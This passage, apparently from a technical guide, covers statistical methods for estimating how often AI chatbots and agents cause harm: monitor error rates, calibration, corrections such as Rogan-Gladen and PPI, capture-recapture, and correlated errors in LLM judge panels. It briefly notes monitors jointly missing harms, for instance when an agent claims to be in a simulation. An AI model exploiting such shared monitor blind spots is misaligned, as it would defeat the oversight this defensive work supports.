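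Self-driving cars offer a rare chance to test how well an incident database follows real trends, because California requires companies that test them on public roads to report every collision. Abraham and colleagues compared monthly collision reports with self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database from 2019 to early 2025. The correlation was 0.12. Allowing for a delay of up to six months in either direction raised it to at most 0.20, which could still be due to chance.

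They also used each source to assign every month to one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion". The two sources gave the same phase for 15% of months, compared with 10% expected by chance (kappa 0.06). The collision reports showed five abrupt changes, and the database showed only two of them.

This is a harsh test of a database that had between zero and four such incidents a month. Counts that small vary by chance, so the monthly correlation would be weak even if reporting habits never changed. Mengesha and colleagues compare whole years, which removes some of this noise, so the result doesn't refute their claim. It does mean that short-term changes in the database are a poor guide to changes in harm.

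A less demanding approach is to assume a limit on how much reporting could have changed. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu et al., 2025) uses this reasoning to compare groups of people. If a group files 75% more reports than its share of the population would predict, and its ratio of reports to actual harms is at most 25% above average, then its true rate of harm is at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4 times the average. By the same arithmetic, if reports per use rise by 75% from one year to the next, an analyst who can defend the assumption that reports per harm rose by no more than 25% can conclude that harm per use rose by at least 40%.

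### What the law requires companies to report

Mandatory reporting could make coverage more stable, but existing AI laws apply to few companies or few kinds of harm. Mengesha and colleagues describe the reporting duties as of May 2026, and the main dates below update their account to late 2026.

| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Companies that supply or use them | Serious incidents, to national authorities | Originally due to apply from August 2026; the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025 |
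| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Companies that supply them | Serious incidents, to the EU AI Office | In force since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | A handful of frontier developers | Catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | A handful of frontier developers | Catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control | Starts in January 2027 |

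None of these laws requires the reports to be made public, and the EU has no duty to combine the reports its different authorities receive. The EU's definition of a serious incident also leaves out many harms that most people would call serious. Outside researchers will therefore probably still depend on news articles to learn about most harms.

Companies also can't report what they haven't noticed. If a reporting deadline runs from the date a company discovers an incident, the countdown for Anthropic's January intrusion would not have started until August. Each new law also changes reporting habits, so a rise in reports after it takes effect may be weak evidence that harm has increased.

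### Checking what the monitor left unflagged

A developer can estimate how much a monitor misses by having people read a random sample of the cases it did not flag. In the running example, the monitor left 989,210 conversations unflagged, 200 of them harmful. Suppose reviewers read 3,000 of the unflagged conversations and find no harm.

This sounds reassuring, but it shows very little. If a share $p$ of unflagged conversations is harmful, the chance of finding none in $n$ readings is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that still gives at least a 5% chance of finding none is approximately

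$$p_{\max} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 3,000 readings, that is 0.1%, or about 990 missed conversations. The monitor caught 800, so its sensitivity could be as low as 800 / 1,790, or 45%. Although the monitor actually missed 200 conversations, reviewers would find none of them in 3,000 readings more than half the time.

Reading 30,000 conversations would turn up about six harmful ones, from which the developer could estimate that the monitor had missed between about 70 and 430. This range is useful, but getting it takes ten times as much work.

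Reviewers can find more missed cases by concentrating on conversations that the monitor scored just below its threshold. Suppose that 150 of the 200 missed cases are among the 20,000 highest-scoring unflagged conversations. Reviewers who read 2,000 of those would find about 15. But if they read only 1,000 of the remaining 969,210 and find nothing, that group could still contain about 2,900 harmful conversations. Reading near the threshold helps reviewers learn what kinds of harm the monitor narrowly misses, but it can't rule out harms that the monitor scores very low.

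These calculations assume that reviewers recognise every harm they read. If they recognise only 80%, the limit of 990 rises to about 1,240. Reading more conversations does not reveal harms that fall outside the transcript.

### Estimating harms that two monitors both missed

A second monitor can also help estimate how many cases were missed. Suppose one monitor finds 60 harmful events and another finds 50, people have confirmed them all, and 30 appear on both lists. Together, the monitors have found 80 different events.

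The second monitor found 30 of the first monitor's 60 events, or half. If it also finds half of all events, its 50 finds imply a total of 100:

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{60 \times 50}{30} = 100$$

Here, $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of events that each monitor found, and $m$ is the number that both found. About 20 events were therefore found by neither monitor. Ecologists use this method, capture-recapture, to count animals, and epidemiologists use it to estimate how many cases of a disease are missing from their records.

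The method assumes that the two monitors detect events independently of each other. Monitors that miss the same kinds of events violate this assumption. Suppose neither monitor can detect another 50 harmful events, perhaps because both accept an agent's claim to be in a simulation. The lists still contain 60 and 50 events, with 30 on both, so the estimate is still 100, although the true total is 150.

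A milder version of the problem arises when both monitors catch most obvious harms but miss many subtle ones. Their lists then overlap heavily, which lowers the estimate. Since language models tend to make some of the same errors, an estimate from two LLM judges is best treated as a minimum.

Other problems push the estimate up. Two monitors that specialise in different harms will record few of the same events, and if they share none, the formula gives no finite estimate. False alarms raise the estimate because they usually appear on only one list. Failing to recognise that two reports describe the same event also raises it, and this is a particular risk with incident databases.

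The two people who read 80 rounds of the ordering agent's conversations flagged 15 and 9 rounds, with 8 in common. That implies a total of 15 × 9 / 8, or about 17 rounds with defects. They flagged 16 different rounds between them, so by this estimate they missed only one. The true number is probably higher, because both read the same transcripts with the same instructions, and a defect that was hard for one to spot was probably hard for the other.

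Anthropic's two searches found three and four intrusions, with three in common. That overlap implies a total of four, which looks even more reassuring, but the numbers are tiny, the first search did not cover the January transcript, and staff already knew about all four incidents before the wider search. Both searches also relied on AI to read transcripts, so they could have missed the same incidents.

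Two sources make a better pair when they fail for different reasons. One example is an LLM judge that reads transcripts, paired with a channel where users report what happened to them afterwards. Two news-based databases are a poor pair because both are likely to miss any harm that no journalist heard about.

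## Turning monitor scores and flags into trustworthy rates

A developer can't measure how often a chatbot does harm by simply counting flags. In the running example, only 7.4% of the monitor's 10,790 flags are correct, and its flag rate of 1.08% is almost 11 times the true rate of 0.1%.

At such a low base rate, specificity matters much more than sensitivity. Raising the monitor's sensitivity from 80% to 100% would raise its precision only from 7.4% to 9.1%, but raising its specificity from 99% to 99.9% would raise precision to about 44%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam et al., 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to rule-breaking content. Pinterest's staff tune the LLM judge's instructions to minimise false positives, as long as sensitivity stays high enough.

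### What a calibrated score means

Many monitors give each conversation a score between 0 and 1. A monitor is calibrated if its scores match how often harm occurs, so that about 80% of the conversations scored 0.8 are harmful. A developer with such a monitor could estimate the rate of harm by averaging the scores of all conversations.

To check calibration, the developer sorts labelled cases into bins by score and compares each bin's average score with the share of its cases that are harmful. Here is an invented example with 1,000 cases.

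| Bin | Cases | Average score | Share harmful | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low scores | 600 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Middle scores | 200 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| High scores | 200 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

A reliability diagram plots the average score in each bin against the share of harmful cases. The points for a calibrated monitor lie on the diagonal. Here they all lie below it, which means that the scores are too high. The expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps, weighted by the number of cases in each bin:

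$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\lvert s_b - h_b\rvert$$

Bin $b$ contains $n_b$ of the $n$ cases, with an average score of $s_b$ and a harmful share of $h_b$. In the example, the ECE is 0.13. Researchers often apply the same method to a monitor's confidence in its verdicts, comparing it with the share that are correct. A monitor that is 90% confident but right only 70% of the time is overconfident.

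### How well calibrated safety classifiers are

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six general-purpose language models on about 1,400 items from seven safety benchmarks, roughly half of them harmful. All six were overconfident, with an expected calibration error (ECE) between 0.126 and 0.368. Four guard models, language models trained to flag unsafe text, had an average ECE of about 0.13 on benchmarks that did not overlap with their training data, while the general-purpose models averaged 0.205. Most of these models date from 2024, so the figures may not apply to the newest ones.

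According to Hu, *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) had already documented overconfidence in nine guard models. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) report an average ECE of 0.138 for the newer Qwen3Guard and 0.088 for their own guard model. Qwen3Guard was the best of the models they tested at ranking unsafe text above safe text, so a monitor can rank cases well and still give misleading probabilities.

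A monitor can have a low ECE and still miss much of the harm. OLMo-2-7B, one of the best-calibrated models in Hu's test, had an ECE of 0.127 but missed 54% of the harmful items.

A simple fix for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which shrinks every score $s$ towards 0.5:

$$\log\frac{s'}{1-s'} = \frac{1}{T}\,\log\frac{s}{1-s}$$

The developer chooses the temperature $T$ that best fits a set of labelled cases. Hu needed values from 2.7 to 9.0. A score of 0.99 becomes about 0.85 when $T$ is 2.7 and about 0.62 when it is 9.0. Hu fitted $T$ on half of the items and tested it on the other half, where the ECE fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6. Rescaling doesn't change the order of the cases or any verdict at a threshold of 0.5.

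This fix does not carry over to traffic with a different base rate. Suppose half of the cases in a test set are harmful, and 80% of those that score 0.8 are harmful, so the odds of harm at that score are 4 to 1. If only one conversation in 1,000 is harmful in real traffic, and the harmful and harmless conversations otherwise resemble those in the test, the odds at the same score fall to 4 to 999, or about a 0.4% chance of harm.

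Averaging scores to get a rate also requires far better calibration than Hu found. In the running example, the average score of the unflagged conversations should be 0.0002. If it is 0.001 instead, the estimate includes about 790 harmful conversations that don't exist, which nearly doubles the estimated rate. This error adds less than 0.001 to the ECE.

### Calibration when experts split

If a monitor's scores reflect how experts split on a case, checking them against majority labels makes the monitor look badly calibrated. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (2022) calls this a fundamental problem and proposes comparing scores with the full distribution of human judgements. A score of 0.8 should then mean that 80% of experts would call the case harmful.

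A rough check of a monitor's scores needs only one expert label per reply. Suppose a monitor scores 100 replies at 0.6 each, and for each reply, 60% of a large panel of experts would call it harmful. If one randomly chosen expert labels each reply, about 60 replies will be labeled harmful, which matches the score. But the result would be the same if every expert agreed that 60 of the replies were harmful and 40 were not. To distinguish these situations, the developer needs labels from several experts for each reply.

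Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, studied 9,553 bullying comments on Instagram that five online workers had each graded. All five chose the same grade for only 4.1% of the comments. Two models could match the majority grade about equally often but differ greatly in how well they matched the spread of grades. Adjusting an existing model's probabilities after training achieved most of the possible improvement, and retraining on the spread added little. Matching the share of raters who choose each grade is therefore a practical target for developers who already have a working monitor, provided they kept each rater's label.

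The target still depends on who is on the panel. Using an irony dataset, Bisharat and colleagues found that a model trained on the spread of labels matched both men's and women's judgements better than one trained on majority labels. But the gap in how well it matched the two groups did not shrink, because the model gives only one prediction per comment.

### OpenAI's estimates for ChatGPT

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It warned that these conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can significantly change the figures. The company also expects the estimates to change as its definitions and methods improve.

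The announcement gives no sensitivity or specificity for these estimates. A monitor with 99.93% specificity would wrongly flag 0.07% of unaffected users, producing an apparent rate of 0.07% even if nobody had psychosis or mania. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of unsafe conversations. For every 100 million users, 0.07% is 70,000 people, so readers need to know how many of them might be false alarms. The true rate could also be higher than OpenAI's estimate if the monitor misses many cases.

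### Correcting the flag rate for known errors

If a developer knows the monitor's error rates, simple algebra can recover the true rate. Let $\theta$ be the true rate of harm and $p$ the apparent rate, which is the share of conversations that the monitor flags. The flags consist of harmful conversations that the monitor caught and harmless ones that it wrongly flagged:

$$p = \theta \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-\theta)(1-\text{specificity})$$

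Solving for $\theta$ gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

$$\theta = \frac{p + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

In the running example, this gives (0.01079 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.00079 / 0.79 = 0.1%, which is the true rate.

However, the developer has to estimate the specificity, and a tiny error in it ruins the result.

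| Assumed specificity | Corrected rate of harm |
|---|---|
| 98.90% | −0.03% |
| 98.95% | 0.04% |
| 99.00% | 0.10% |
| 99.05% | 0.16% |
| 99.10% | 0.23% |

Errors in sensitivity matter much less. If the developer assumes 70% or 90% instead of 80%, the corrected rate is still between 0.09% and 0.11%.

The number of harmless cases that people must label to estimate specificity to within 0.05 percentage points, with 95% confidence, is

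$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.99 \times 0.01}{0.0005^2} \approx 152{,}000$$

The corrected rate could still be anywhere from 0.04% to 0.16%. If people instead labelled 152,000 randomly chosen conversations and ignored the monitor, they would find about 152 harmful ones and could estimate the rate to within about 0.016 percentage points, four times as precisely.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues worked out when a corrected LLM judge gives a more precise estimate than the same number of human labels alone in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026). The judge does best when it is accurate and the true rate is near 50%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two chatbot answers, met the condition for greater precision, but GPT-4.1-mini met it on an easier benchmark.

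Pinterest applies the correction once the false positive rate reaches about 10% of the measured rate. In the running example, the false positive rate is 93% of the measured rate, so the correction is badly needed but too unstable to rely on.

### When a monitor flags nothing

The correction fails if there are no flags. Zhang and colleagues point this out for the ordering agent's gate, which passed every round in one batch even though people found defects. When the apparent rate is zero, the numerator is the specificity minus 1, which can't be positive, so the corrected rate is zero or negative however many defects there are. If a monitor can never flag anything, its sensitivity is 0% and its specificity is 100%, so the formula becomes 0/0.

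If tests on similar traffic have shown that a monitor catches 80% of harms, a million conversations without a flag are strong evidence that harm is very rare. If nobody knows the monitor's sensitivity, Zhang and colleagues are right to conclude that the absence of flags reveals nothing about the true rate. Telling these two situations apart requires human labels.

### Estimating the rate from a labelled sample

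Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses human labels to measure the monitor's average error directly. People label a random sample of $m$ conversations, and the developer subtracts the monitor's average error in this sample from its overall flag rate:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{PPI}} = p - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left(\hat{Y}_j - Y_j\right)$$

$\hat{Y}_j$ is 1 if the monitor flags conversation $j$, and $Y_j$ is 1 if people label it harmful. In the running example, the monitor flags 1.079% of conversations and people label 0.1% harmful, so the average error $\hat{Y}_j - Y_j$ is 0.979 percentage points. Subtracting that error from the flag rate gives 0.1%.

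A refined version, PPI++, starts from the human labels and uses the monitor only for an adjustment:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{PPI++}} = \bar{Y} + \lambda\,(p - p_m)$$

Here, $\bar{Y}$ is the share of the sample that people label harmful, and $p_m$ is the share of the sample that the monitor flags. If the sample contains too few flagged conversations, the adjustment raises the estimate. The weight $\lambda$ depends on how informative a flag is. In the running example, the best weight is about 0.07, because a flag raises the probability of harm by only about 7 percentage points.

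Stratified review samples flagged and unflagged conversations separately and then weights each group by its share of all traffic:

$$\hat\theta = w_F h_F + w_U h_U$$

The weights $w_F$ and $w_U$ are the shares of conversations that the monitor flags and leaves unflagged, and $h_F$ and $h_U$ are the shares of each group that people find harmful. In the running example, the overall harm rate is 0.01079 × 0.0741 + 0.98921 × 0.0002, or 0.1%.

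The table compares the methods on the running example, assuming people label 31,000 conversations without mistakes. The margins come from standard variance formulas.

| Method | Approximate 95% margin around the true rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | ±0.14 points |
| PPI | ±0.11 points |
| Human labels alone, random sample | ±0.035 points |
| PPI++ | ±0.034 points |
| Stratified review, 5,000 flagged and 26,000 unflagged | ±0.019 points |

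For rare harms, choosing which conversations to label helps much more than choosing a better formula. PPI++ barely improves on simple counting, but a random sample would need about 108,000 labels to match the stratified sample.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared several of these estimators on human votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models. They used 10% of the votes, fewer than 50 per pair of models, to correct two LLM judges. The 90% intervals for the share of votes that Claude won averaged 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++, 0.35 to 0.44 with PPI and 0.76 to 0.96 with Rogan-Gladen. An interval 0.96 wide covers nearly every possible value from 0 to 1. The uncorrected judges gave narrow intervals, but in several comparisons these never contained the true value. The methods rank in the same order as in the table, but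 the study does not test them on rare harms, because these win rates were close to 50%.

Pinterest gives each item its own chance of selection, proportional to its views multiplied by a risk score, instead of dividing items into two groups. It then weights each sampled item to offset that chance. Compared with sampling by views alone, this made violating items 6 to 11 times as common in the samples. The scores affect only which items get labelled, so a worse scoring model widens the interval around the estimate without biasing it. Relying too heavily on the scores can also widen the interval. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, raising the scores to the fourth power made it 2.9 times as wide as using them unchanged.

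Any sample that over-represents some cases needs such weights. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), an LLM judge's labels for psychological risk factors agreed with one human annotator's 92.4% of the time. The sample deliberately included more of the rare positive cases, so, as the paper warns, this figure is not the accuracy for the whole population. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) handled this problem well by sampling a judge's verdicts by category, hiding the verdicts from the raters, and using weights to undo the uneven sampling.

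Correcting a monitor's rates takes considerable human work. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) reports that estimates from UK police logs became trustworthy only after repeated model runs, extensive human review and statistical correction. But a single reviewer supplied the human labels, so that person's errors carried over into the estimates.

### Why error rates from test cases do not transfer

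Lee and colleagues show that Rogan-Gladen still works when the labelled set has a different base rate from the traffic, as long as the monitor's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. PPI doesn't work in this case, because it applies the monitor's average error on the labelled set to the traffic. If half of the labelled conversations in the running example were harmful, the monitor would flag 40.5% of the labelled set, 9.5 points too few. PPI would add those 9.5 points to the flag rate in ordinary traffic and estimate that 10.6% of conversations were harmful, when the true rate is 0.1%.

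But sensitivity and specificity often do change, because they depend on how difficult the cases are. Medical researchers call this spectrum bias. A test that easily tells very sick patients from healthy volunteers may do much worse on people with mild or confusing symptoms.

Suppose 1% of harmless conversations look dangerous, such as those of novelists writing about suicide. The monitor wrongly flags half of these and about 0.5% of all other harmless conversations, so its specificity on ordinary traffic is 99%. On a hard test in which half of the harmless cases look dangerous, its specificity is only about 75%. With that figure, the Rogan-Gladen formula gives a corrected rate of about −44%. If the test instead includes only easy harmless cases, specificity is 99.5% and the corrected rate is 0.72%, which is seven times too high.

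Real monitors vary this much. Lek and colleagues found that the guard model WildGuard wrongly flagged 23% of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito. This figure is useful for finding weaknesses, but not for correcting a flag rate on ordinary traffic.

Error rates also differ between kinds of harm. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) checked a classifier of AI security incidents against 1,200 human-labelled cases. Precision, the share of incidents assigned to a category that actually belonged there, ranged from 93% in one category to 13% in another. A developer who reports rates for several harms therefore needs a separate correction for each.

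The safest source of error rates is a random sample of the traffic. Pinterest's staff take the items for human checks from the same random sample they use to estimate the rate.

### When a correction reverses a comparison

Developers often want to know which of two models is more harmful. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that estimating the monitor's error rates once and using them for both models, which halves the labelling work, can produce a confident answer that ranks the models in the wrong order.

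Fiedler used two LLM judges to grade the answers that Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B gave to biology questions. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's. The table shows the estimated gap, and a negative number means Qwen appears better.

| Method | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 | −21.8 |
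| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| PPI++, separate labels for each model | +14.9 | +13.7 |

Correcting with shared error rates made the comparison worse than leaving it uncorrected, and the 95% intervals excluded zero. Using separate error rates avoided this false confidence, but the intervals were too wide to be useful. PPI++ got the direction right but greatly overestimated the gap.

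The judges were much better at grading Qwen's answers than Gemma's. Fiedler measures this with Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. A J of 0 means the judge does no better than guessing. For Mistral Large, J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's. J is also the denominator of the Rogan-Gladen formula, so a small J magnifies any error in the numerator.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between them, with confidence intervals. This would have exposed the problem on the biology questions but helped less on mathematics, where the difference in J was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Gemma's true lead in mathematics was only 0.3 points, but the shared correction put Qwen ahead by 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other.

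For rare harms, a far smaller difference in error rates can reverse a comparison. Suppose chatbot A does harm in 0.1% of conversations and chatbot B in 0.05%. The monitor's specificity is 99.0% for A but 98.9% for B, perhaps because B writes longer answers. If the developer uses A's error rates for both, B's corrected rate is 0.18%, so B appears almost twice as harmful as A when it is actually safer. The difference in J is 0.001, too small to detect with any practical number of labels. Stratified review of each chatbot's conversations avoids the problem because it doesn't rely on assumed error rates.

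### How often to measure again

Error rates can change whenever the monitor, its instructions, the monitored model or its users change. When Hu merely swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag", the main type of error reversed, for example from false alarms to missed harm, in four of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning reversed the main type of error in only one combination.

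At Pinterest, people review a random part of each day's sample, and staff retest the LLM judge on expert-labelled cases periodically and whenever its underlying model changes. If the measured rate jumps, the judge labels the same items again, and experts review the flagged items that contributed most to the jump. Pinterest keeps its rates of sensitive violations confidential, so outsiders can't check how accurate the results are.

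A small daily check catches large changes in a monitor's false alarm rate but not small ones. If people review 200 harmless conversations a day and the monitor's specificity is 99%, they will see about 28 false alarms in two weeks. If the false alarm rate doubles, they will see about 56, which is a clear warning. If specificity slips to 98.9%, they will see about 31, which is well within normal variation, but that slip would more than double the corrected rate in the running example. Daily checks can therefore show when a monitor needs attention, but a developer who publishes a rate should base it on a new stratified sample from the period the rate covers.

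When a monitor or a definition changes, the developer should run the old and new versions on the same conversations for a while. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether a change in the published rate comes from the chatbot or from the measurement. For this reason, OpenAI warns that its future figures may not be directly comparable with past figures.

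## What to do when monitors disagree

When one monitor flags a conversation and another doesn't, the right response depends on why they disagree. If only one of three monitors received the message in which a user mentioned a suicide plan, a developer who takes a majority vote will discard the best evidence.

### Five sources of disagreement

A disputed case can have more than one of the sources below. The cheaper tests come first.

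| Source | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Random variation | Rerun the same monitor on the same case | Average several runs |
| A strict or lenient monitor | Compare flag rates on the same cases | Set a new threshold |
| An unclear rubric | See whether careful experts also split | Rewrite the rubric |
| Missing context | Show the monitors more of the record | Include that part of the record routinely |
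| A difference in values | See what remains after the other tests | Report the split |

Random variation can change many individual verdicts while barely changing the total. The judge in *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) compared two models' answers to the same prompts. On a rerun with nothing changed, 21.2% of its verdicts were different, but the total score moved by only 0.5 to 1.2 points. The two models were about equally good, which probably made close calls unusually common.

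A monitor is most likely to change its verdict when rerun on the same item if its probability is close to the decision threshold. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), one judge checked the same items five times. On one set, about 3% of its verdicts changed at least once, and in all of those cases its average probability was within 0.1 of the 0.5 threshold.

If the errors in different runs are independent, averaging $n$ runs divides the typical error by $\sqrt{n}$. Averaging five runs therefore cuts it by 55%, and averaging ten cuts it by 68%. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) reports a similar pattern for safety scores, with the largest gains between one run and five. With ten runs, scores were stable to about one point in 100.

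Reruns also give a baseline for other tests. Suppose a monitor changes 5% of its verdicts on an identical rerun and 8% after a developer edits the rubric. Only the extra 3 points are evidence that the edit had an effect. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) uses this method to separate the effect of a changed safety policy from noise.

Averaging doesn't help with errors that a monitor makes every time. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, collected 50 answers per question from language models. In one comparison on hard science questions, the answers were highly consistent in 77% of cases, and 48% of those consistent answers were wrong.

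Flag rates on the same cases show whether one monitor is stricter than another. Suppose monitor A flags 2% of conversations and monitor B flags 1%. The developer can raise A's threshold until it also flags 1%. If the two then flag nearly the same conversations, they differed only in strictness. Their agreement doesn't show which flag rate is right, so the developer should use human labels to set the final threshold.

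Changing the threshold can't fix a monitor that ranks cases badly. The three judges in *Detecting Is Not Resolving* (2026) overestimated danger by factors of 2.1 to 3.7. Two human raters agreed fairly well with each other (kappa 0.66), but the two judges compared with them had almost no agreement with either, so any threshold for those judges would flag many of the wrong cases.

A high flag rate can also mean that a monitor follows a different rule. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, compared six judges on chatbot replies that included advice in regulated fields such as finance. Claude Haiku 4.5 stood out by calling most of these replies unsafe, on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice. The developer has to decide whether the chatbot may give this advice and write the decision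 into the rubric.

An unclear rubric is harder to diagnose because several experts have to read the full record. If they agree on what happened but interpret the instructions differently, the developer should rewrite the instructions and test them on new cases. More rater training will help only if the rubric is clear.

Monitors sometimes disagree because a clear rubric doesn't fit the case. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) deleted the second half of the user's last message in medical conversations, and four LLM judges decided whether chatbots' replies dealt appropriately with the missing information. The judges were unanimous on 88% of replies when the deletion left too little information for a safe answer, but on only 56% when the user wanted help with an administrative or rewriting task, to which the question hardly applied. A "not applicable" option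 would probably have removed some of this disagreement, although Afrasyab sorted the prompts alone and warns that the categories overlap.

A developer can test for missing context by rerunning the monitors with more of the transcript. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) automates a version of this for factual questions. If a judge model has low confidence in its verdict on an answer, it searches the web and tries again. If its confidence is still low, it abstains and marks the case for human review. A harm monitor could fetch earlier messages or an agent's logs in the same way. But this would miss verdicts that are confident and wrong, so the developer should also rerun some confident verdicts with the full record.

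Some disagreements remain after all of these tests. The three psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study, for example, had different but coherent ideas of what makes a chatbot's reply good. In such cases the developer still has to choose a rule for the monitor to follow, but should also publish how the reviewers split, for instance by stating that four of six considered a reply harmful.

### The arithmetic of voting

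Suppose three monitors each have the sensitivity (80%) and specificity (99%) of the monitor in the running example, and their errors are independent. They all read the same 1,000,000 conversations, of which 1,000 are harmful. A majority vote flags a harmful conversation if two or three monitors catch it, which has a probability of

$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.896$$

The same calculation with a false alarm rate of 1% gives a probability of 0.000298 that the majority flags a harmless conversation.

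| Rule | Harms caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 800 | 9,990 | 7.4% |
| Flag if any of the three flags | 992 | about 29,700 | 3.2% |
| Flag if at least two flag | 896 | about 298 | 75% |
| Flag only if all three flag | 512 | about 1 | 99.8% |
| Three identical monitors, any rule | 800 | 9,990 | 7.4% |

Majority voting catches more harms than a single monitor and removes 97% of the false alarms. But it doesn't help if the monitors are identical, because they always vote the same way.

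Real monitors fall in between. Suppose half of each monitor's false alarms come from conversations that all three wrongly flag, such as those of novelists writing about suicide. A majority vote then produces about 5,070 false alarms instead of 298, and precision falls from 75% to 15%.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two monitors make the same mistake:

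$$P(\text{both wrong}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Here, $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the monitors' false alarm rates, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors. If each monitor has a false alarm rate of 1% and their errors are uncorrelated, both would wrongly flag the same 100 or so of the 999,000 harmless conversations. With a correlation of 0.25, the average that Gorbett and colleagues measured for models' written verdicts, they would share about 2,600 false alarms.

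Combining models from different families is a natural remedy, but it helped little in a test by Gorbett and colleagues. They used probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. With one kind of probe, mixing families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which two models accepted the same false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, that rate rose slightly.

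This result may be too pessimistic for harm monitors. The models in these tests made so many errors that they would often have been wrong together by chance. When false alarms are as rare as in the running example, nearly all shared errors come from correlation. If correlations are similar at such low error rates, the same drop in correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 would cut shared false alarms from about 3,700 to 2,700.

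Models from different developers can still make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* describes two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, that gave the same answer to more than 99.8% of the questions they both got wrong.

### How many independent votes a panel provides

Nine judges can be worth little more than two. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, and the effective number of independent votes is

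$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.39} \approx 2.2$$

where $k$ is the number of judges. The same formula reproduces Hossain and colleagues' estimate for their ten judges. At a correlation of 0.39, even an unlimited number of judges would provide only 1/0.39, or about 2.6, independent votes.

The panel's majority vote matched the human majority on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge did so on 71.8%. Kohli estimates that a panel of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Weighting the votes with Dawid and Skene's model lowered the panel's accuracy to 70.7%.

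All nine judges agreed on 319 items, and 9.1% of those unanimous verdicts differed from the human majority. If the judges' errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 0.02%. Some of these differences may not be errors, because people often disagree about such sentences.

Panels did no better in other fields. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, and the best single model was right on 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between three models' forecasting errors, while 0.1 to 0.3 is typical among human forecasters.

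Average correlations between pairs of monitors don't show how often all the monitors fail at once, and no voting rule can find a harm that they all missed. Suppose each of three monitors misses two of four harms, and every pair has one miss in common. If all the pairs share the same miss, no monitor catches that harm, but if each pair shares a different one, each harm is caught by at least one monitor.

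In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) directly measured how often all the models failed on the same question. On one set of mathematics problems, all 67 models failed on the same 17 of 330 questions (5.2%), about 2.5 times as many as expected from the correlations between pairs of models.

In *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, Hu and Qu (2026) had six open models judge the safety of items from six datasets. On average, a single model wrongly flagged 36.4% of harmless items. Majority voting lowered this to 21.6%, but would have lowered it to 8.6% if the models' errors had been independent.

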